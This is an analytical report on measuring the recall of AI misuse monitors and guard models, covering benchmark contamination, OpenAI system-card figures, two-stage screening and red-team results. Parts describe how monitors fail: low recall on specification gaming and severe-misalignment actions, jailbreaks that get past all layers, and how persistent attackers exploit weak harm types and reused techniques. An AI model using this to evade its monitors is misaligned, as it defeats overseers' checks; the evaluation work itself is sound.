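Guard models are often trained on data from the same collections used to test them. Hu notes that the training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, and reports those results separately. Iris's training data includes items from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, and its public test sets include WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0. Ovalle and colleagues removed duplicates of test items from the large unlabelled part of Iris's training data.

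A monitor still has an advantage on familiar kinds of material after duplicates of its training data are removed from the test set. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on examples of unsafe code, and none of the training answers appeared in their test set. Its miss rate on unsafe code fell from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%. The same monitor missed 86% of cases of specification gaming, another kind of misbehaviour in code.

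The writing style of the model that wrote a test can even raise a monitor's recall. In an early run of BELLS-O, the small model Ministral 3B had a recall of about 97%, well ahead of every other system. An uncensored model from the same Mistral family had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests. After Waibl and colleagues paraphrased those 380, Ministral's recall fell to 94%, and no other score changed much. Because only those 380 requests changed, the overall drop of three points corresponds to a drop of about nine points on them.

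BELLS has a related weakness, since GPT-4 helped label its prompts and then came first in the ranking. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* acknowledges that this may have given GPT-4 a slight advantage, although people reviewed the borderline and harmful labels.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when most good monitors score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Ovalle and colleagues report that many models have an F1 above 95% on several public sets, and suggest that these sets are close to saturation. On the filtered HarmBench requests, all seven models they tested exceed 95%. Iris missed one of the 139 requests and DeepSeek missed two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

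With the original labels, however, only one of their 70 scores on the public sets is above 95%. The scores saturate only after the filter removes items whose labels two strong models reject. If those labels were wrong, the benchmarks were already nearly saturated and label errors were lowering the scores. If some of the labels were right, the filter removed difficult cases and made the benchmarks look easier than they are. It would help to have people label a sample of the removed items without knowing the models' verdicts.

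Some of the sets are easy tests for guards. HarmBench and StrongREJECT were designed to test whether a language model refuses harmful requests, so the harmful intent is usually obvious. Kang and colleagues make this criticism of several such datasets. In the 14-guard comparison, the five guards with the best overall recall each caught at least 99% of the HarmBench prompts.

### Would one common benchmark help?

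A common benchmark would remove many of the differences described above. Hu argues that results from separate datasets, with their own prompts and labels, are not directly comparable, and that testers should run every monitor on the same items. The benchmark would help most if an independent group ran it. Waibl and colleagues point out that the company behind one existing index sells guardrails, and that its products lead most of the index's categories.

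The main objection is that operators need different policies. Kang and colleagues argue that a category such as privacy violation means different things on social media and in a human resources department. Their results support this: Granite Guardian does best on finance and human resources, while other guards do better on social media. Hu's benchmark therefore keeps each dataset's original labels instead of imposing one policy.

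The BELLS team keeps its full dataset private so that developers can't train on it, but outsiders then can't check the labels. BELLS-O instead lets researchers request access to its datasets.

Relying on one benchmark would also give a single team's choices a lot of influence. BELLS found that general-purpose language models clearly beat specialised monitors, while BELLS-O found that the best guards match general-purpose models on ordinary harmful content. BELLS tested jailbreak detectors such as LLM Guard on plain harmful requests, and LLM Guard caught almost none of them. BELLS-O tests each specialised system only on its main task. The two benchmarks also tested different products, so their designs only partly explain the different results.

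A common testing protocol seems more useful than a common safety policy. Testers could share a set of items, run every monitor on them and publish each score and verdict. An operator could then apply its own labels, drop irrelevant categories and set its own false-positive limit without running the monitors again. Testers would need to add new, private items regularly, or the results would soon reflect the monitors' prior exposure to the items instead of their ability to detect unsafe content.

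### When two recall figures are comparable

Two recall figures are directly comparable if both monitors were given the same text for the same harmful cases, labeled under the same policy, and their thresholds flag the same share of the same benign pool. The figures for Iris and Qwen3.8-27B on ISE meet these conditions, although only Iris was trained on the policy. Qwen3Guard's 84% in the 14-guard comparison and its 95% in BELLS-O meet almost none of them.

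If monitors are tested on different harmful cases, reweighting recall by type corrects for the proportions of the types but not for how difficult the cases within each type are. Recall computed from default verdicts can't be adjusted for differences in false-positive rate unless the testers publish the monitors' scores. Even without scores, one monitor ranks above another if it has higher recall and a lower false-positive rate on the same cases.

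Missing verdicts can also distort a comparison. Harsh and colleagues exclude cases where a guard gave no usable verdict, while Ovalle and colleagues count them as errors. In the 14-guard comparison, GuardReasoner has a recall of 51%. Its published miss rates, which are calculated over all harmful samples, imply that it gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of them. Counting those as misses would reduce its recall to about 41% and put it behind ShieldGemma.

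For readers to check a recall figure, a report should state:

- the source and number of harmful and harmless cases, and what happened to borderline ones;
- the text that the monitor read, and the text that the label describes;
- the label policy, who applied it, and how often a second labeller agreed;
- the monitor's version, prompt, mode and reasoning setting;
- the threshold, how the tester chose it, and the false-positive rate on a named benign pool;
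- the treatment of missing or unreadable verdicts;
- recall for each source and type of harm, with the number of cases;
- any training data from the same sources as the test;
- the score and verdict for every item, or at least a way for other researchers to get them.

The item-level results are especially useful for judging small differences. In BELLS-O, PolyGuard and Ministral 3B both caught 92.9% of harmful requests, and Qwen3Guard caught 94.9%. The difference from Qwen3Guard was statistically significant for PolyGuard but not for Ministral 3B, because the test depends on which requests each pair of monitors disagreed about, and the percentages don't show this.

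## Recall figures reported for deployed systems

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models, include recall figures for the monitors that screen traffic to its models. The main figures lie between 80.6% and 96.0%. Each comes from a test set that OpenAI assembled and labelled, and the choice of cases can raise or lower recall, so none of the figures is recall in deployment.

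### Two system cards, a year apart

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse the web and run code for a user. OpenAI screened its traffic for biological threats in two stages. A topic classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a reasoning monitor then judged whether it was dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports separate results for each stage. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for the two stages combined and also covers cybersecurity.

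| Monitor | What it should flag | Test cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | Anything related to biology | Prompts and responses that represent real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology content | Jailbreaks that an earlier version missed, and borderline cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6, both stages | High-risk biology content | Borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic cases | 94.8% | Not reported |
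| GPT-5.6, both stages | High-risk cybersecurity content | The same three kinds | 80.6% | Not reported |

The topic classifier's 96.0% is its recall on all biology content, harmful or harmless, so a homework question about cells counts as much as a request for help with a weapon. OpenAI chose the threshold to give at least 95% recall, using labels it calls synthetic, which probably means that a language model assigned them. Recall on dangerous content could be higher than 96.0% if dangerous requests use more technical vocabulary, or lower if people disguise the subject.

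The two precision figures also mean different things. Since the topic classifier's test set resembles traffic, its precision of 73.7% is a reasonable estimate of how much of the escalated content is really about biology. The reasoning monitor's 64.7% applies only to a set of difficult cases, and OpenAI doesn't report what share of those cases are harmful. If half are, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless cases, and if a fifth are, about 11%.

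For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall without precision or a false-positive rate. It says the cyber safeguards for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI probably widened the range of activity it blocks, because recall could have risen tenfold only if it was 10% or less before. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards hinder some harmless users.

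### When the recall of two stages multiplies

Because the second stage sees only what the first passes on, the recall of the whole system is

R = R₁ × R₂

where R₁ is the share of harmful cases that the first stage passes on, and R₂ is the second stage's recall on those cases.

Multiplying the two figures for ChatGPT agent gives 80.4% (0.960 × 0.838), but this isn't the system's recall. The first figure covers all biology content, and the second was measured on hand-picked difficult cases, not on the harmful cases that the topic classifier passed on.

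The product can be wrong even when both stages are tested on the same cases. Suppose each stage separately reads the same 1,000 harmful cases. The first flags 960 and the second flags 838. How many the system catches depends on the 40 cases that the first stage misses:

| The 40 cases that the first stage misses | System catches | Second stage's recall on the other 960 |
|---|---|---|
| The second stage would miss all of them too | 838 | 87.3% |
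| The second stage would catch 83.8% of them | 804 | 83.8% |
| The second stage would catch all of them | 798 | 83.1% |

Multiplying the separate figures gives the correct result only in the middle row. The range is narrow here because the first stage misses few cases. If the first stage's recall were 80%, the system could catch from 638 to 800 cases.

An end-to-end test, like the one for GPT-5.6, avoids this problem because it counts what the whole system flags. But OpenAI gives one set of figures for all three GPT-5.6 models, whose first stages differ. Sol and the smaller Terra have some topic classifiers that read text and others that read the model's activations, and either kind can send content to the second stage. Luna, the smallest, has only the text classifiers, so its recall may be lower if the activation classifiers catch anything that the text classifiers miss.

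### How the choice of cases moves the figure

A test set built from a monitor's past misses lowers that monitor's measured recall. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful cases in traffic, and its developer builds a test set in which half the cases are typical harmful cases and half are ones the monitor missed. The developer then trains an improved version that catches everything the old one did and half of what it missed. For comparison, a third monitor also has 90% recall in traffic, but its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's.

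| Monitor | Recall in traffic | Recall on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 45% |
| Improved version | 95% | 72.5% |
| Unrelated monitor | 90% | 90% |

The improved version performs best of the three in traffic but scores well below the unrelated monitor on the test set. The reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent was tested on a set of this kind, so its recall on typical dangerous requests may well have been higher than 83.8%. Past misses can show whether a developer has fixed known problems, but not whether the new version has started to miss cases that the old one caught.

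Synthetic cases can raise or lower measured recall. OpenAI added them to the GPT-5.6 test set to cover behaviours it wanted the monitor to catch but had not seen in traffic. Cases that resemble the monitor's synthetic training data will be easy to catch, while those that describe kinds of misuse new to the monitor may be harder than anything in current traffic.

Cases from real traffic can also be unrepresentative, depending on how they were found. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the borderline and high-risk conversations. If an earlier monitor flagged them, measured recall will be too high. The same applies to the investigators' cases if the investigations began with a flag. Choosing borderline cases has the opposite effect, lowering measured recall. OpenAI doesn't report recall for each source or the share of cases from each, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

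For the same reasons, the published figures don't form a trend. The biology recall figures of 83.8% and, a year later, 94.8% don't establish that the miss rate fell by two thirds, because the first describes one stage on difficult cases and the second describes a whole system on a different test set. There is no separate measurement in between. For GPT-5, OpenAI reprinted the ChatGPT agent results because the same monitors protected both products.

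In a comparison that is closer to like for like, OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.6 performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test set from the same three kinds of source and again reports performance similar to GPT-5.5. This suggests that, whatever the headline figures seem to show, the second stage has not changed much over these releases.

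The gap between biology and cybersecurity is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI allows many cybersecurity tasks that attackers also need, such as finding vulnerabilities in code, so the boundary between allowed and forbidden content falls within ordinary professional work. The cybersecurity test set may simply contain more cases near that boundary.

### Checking the prompt and the response

OpenAI breaks down the GPT-5.6 results by what the monitor reads:

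| | Prompt | Response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall". The most natural reading is that a case counts as caught if the monitor flags either its prompt or its response. The overall figure can't be the average over all prompts and responses, because it is higher than both other figures.

If the two checks' misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.123 × 0.103, or 1.3%, of the biology cases, and overall recall would be 98.7%. For cybersecurity, both would miss 0.251 × 0.202, or 5.1%, and overall recall would be 94.9%. The reported recall figures are lower, so the two checks appear to miss many of the same cases.

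The three percentages in each row are enough to work out how the checks overlap, provided that all three refer to the same cases:

| Out of 1,000 harmful cases | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag | 826 | 741 |
| Only the prompt check flags | 51 | 8 |
| Only the response check flags | 71 | 57 |
| Neither flags | 52 | 194 |
| Neither would flag if misses were independent | 13 | 51 |

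The prompt check catches about half of the biology cases that the response check misses, but only 8 of 202 (4%) of such cases in cybersecurity. The correlation between the two checks' misses is about 0.39 for biology and 0.82 for cybersecurity. On these cases, OpenAI would lose almost no cybersecurity recall by dropping the prompt check, though the prompt check can stop a harmful request before the model starts to answer.

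Shared misses could have several causes. Both checks use the same two-stage system, so if the topic classifiers don't recognise the subject of a conversation, neither the prompt nor the response reaches the reasoning model. The reasoning model also applies the same list of threats to both. If the experts who checked the test cases used a different standard for what counts as a threat, the monitor would pass both the prompt and the response in a borderline conversation, and the test would count a disagreement about policy as a miss.

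Another possible explanation is that only some cases give the monitor two chances, because some conversations have a harmful prompt that the model refused and others have an innocent-looking prompt with a harmful response. The prompt and response figures would then have different denominators. With fully independent misses, biology recall would be 94.8% if about 61% of the cases had both a harmful prompt and a harmful response, and the rest were evenly split between the other two types. For cybersecurity, the share would have to be about 18%, which seems low for a set of high-risk conversations, so shared misses are probably at least part of the reason there. The biology figures fit either explanation.

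### Deployment simulation

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in ordinary use. In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final answer in each, and labelled those answers automatically. It estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns.

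Operators can use this prevalence estimate to calculate recall because it counts what the model produces before any monitor blocks it.

To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic. In the median content category, the simulated and real rates differed by a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the harassment rate between about 7.2 and 10.3 per 100,000. Errors were larger for rarer categories, mostly by amounts that chance could explain.

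The check does little to test the labels, though. If the automatic labeller makes the same mistakes on simulated and real answers, the two rates will agree but both will be wrong. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. A labeller that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 25,000 as harassment would add 4 false violations per 100,000, nearly half of the estimate.

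OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported an earlier pilot of the same method, which predicted that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy. That is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs, more than five times the July figure. The pilot used conversations with an older model, and OpenAI has since changed the method so much that it considers its estimates from the GPT-5.5 release unsuitable for comparison with current rates. The drop from 46.6 to 8.6 therefore shows how much an estimate of prevalence can depend on the traffic and the labelling process, not that newer models produce less harassment.

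OpenAI also excluded conversations with images or other media, and conversations from people who didn't let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone who plans to misuse a model has a reason to opt out, so the true rate of serious misuse could be higher than in the sample. Because the simulation replaces only the last answer, it can't show how users would have steered the new model over several turns.

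### From prevalence to recall

An operator could estimate recall by dividing the number of harmful outputs its monitor caught by the number the simulation predicts. Suppose a service handles 10 million turns, and reviewers confirm that the monitor correctly flagged 600 cases of harassment. At a prevalence of 8.6 per 100,000, there should be 860 cases, so recall is 70%. If the prevalence estimate is off by a factor of 1.2, recall could be as low as 58% or as high as 84%. With the pilot's prevalence of 46.6 per 100,000, recall would be 13%.

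This calculation works only if the simulation and the reviewers apply the same label policy to the same kind of traffic. If the reviewers use a broader definition of harassment than the automatic labeller, estimated recall could exceed 100%.

A better method is to run the monitor on the simulated answers and count how many of the harmful ones it flags. Prevalence then cancels out, because the catches and the misses come from the same sample. But estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 harmful answers, and at a prevalence of 8.6 per 100,000 that means simulating and labelling nearly 2.9 million turns. For a kind of harm that occurs once in 10 million turns, as help with biological weapons might, it would take about 2.5 billion.

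People would still have to check the labels. With one false label per 25,000 harmless answers, they would have to remove about 115 false cases from the roughly 360 answers the labeller marked as harmful, and also look for harmful answers it missed. If the labeller and the monitor are similar language models, they will probably miss some of the same answers, which would make estimated recall too high.

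OpenAI has also run simulations on agents, but these produce very few serious cases. Across 50,319 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's labeller rated 42 actions by GPT-6 Sol as severe misalignment. Even if every label were correct, a monitor that caught 34 of those 42 would have an estimated recall of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 91%.

### Tests that measure the whole system

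Developers and outside testers often report how much harmful content gets past all the safeguards together. For GPT-5, Gray Swan's red-teamers submitted 277 successful jailbreaks from 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons, a success rate of about 1%. OpenAI sorted the successful jailbreaks into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor that reads responses would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors.

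This is a recall of 58 out of 58 on answers that the model should have refused but gave, so it is close to the recall on answered requests that Karne recommends, except that this monitor reads responses instead of requests. If the 58 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 94% to 100%. But they come from only six kinds of attack, and if each kind counts as a single observation, the lower end falls to 54%. In separate testing of GPT-5, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found one attack that got past every layer.

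SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measures how often the complete system refuses. Its BioTIER test includes requests that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the first kind and answered 99% of the second, while GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% and answered 95.3%. Recall, the share of the first kind refused, therefore rose, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

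The whole gain could come from a stricter threshold. If the scores for harmful and benign requests followed normal distributions with equal variance, GPT-5.6 Sol would have refused about 86% of the harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. This is only a rough check, because real refusals don't come from a single score, but it gives no reason to think that the newer system is better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones.

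SecureBio's figure of 66.2% is also far below the 94.8% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6's biology monitor. It should be higher, because it counts refusals by the model as well as blocks by the monitor. Assuming that SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its production safeguards, the main reason for the gap is probably that SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about which requests a system should refuse.

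Refusal rates for a whole system can hide which part of it is working. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with production safeguards refused a set of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. When OpenAI turned off the system's classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused these requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all without the classifiers. With the classifiers on, the refusal rate was the same before and after the update, although at first the system depended almost entirely on them. Testing with the classifiers off, as SecureBio did, shows how much harm would follow from each request the classifiers miss.

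Google and Anthropic also use activation probes as monitors. Kramár and colleagues compared monitors for Gemini by an error rate that combines misses and false positives. A combined rate is convenient for choosing a monitor, but two monitors with the same rate can have quite different recall. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview* has probes for three categories of cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of its system card. Anthropic gives only vetted partners access to the model. This changes both the prevalence and the kinds of misuse in the model's traffic, so the probes' recall might not carry over to a model that anyone can use.

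### Persistent attackers

Recall on a fixed test set is an average over the cases its designers chose, but an attacker can choose different ones. Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall on each type of harm, so an attacker who finds a type with low recall can put all the weight on it by attempting only that type.

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can succeed by trying often enough. If a monitor has a recall of R and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets past the monitor is 1 − Rⁿ. At the recall reported for GPT-5.6 in biology, this chance reaches 50% after 13 attempts. At the recall reported for cybersecurity, it is 58% after four. These probabilities are for the monitor alone, and the model may still refuse.

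Banning accounts limits the number of attempts a user can make, unless the user opens new accounts. If an operator bans a user at the third flag and the user gives up after three attempts, the chance that the monitor misses at least one attempt is 15% at a recall of 94.8% and 48% at 80.6%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers reuse what works. A technique that succeeds once may succeed on many other requests, and the monitor's recall on those requests is then close to zero. UK AISI found such techniques against GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch, so a recall of 80.6% on a fixed set does not imply any limit on what a persistent attacker can achieve.

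Developers can add each discovered attack to the test set, but the results then mostly show that known problems are fixed. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against cyber attacks reported for earlier models, none led to a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. But OpenAI also searched for new attacks and found more that got the model to help with exploits. A fixed test set would have missed these attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them too.
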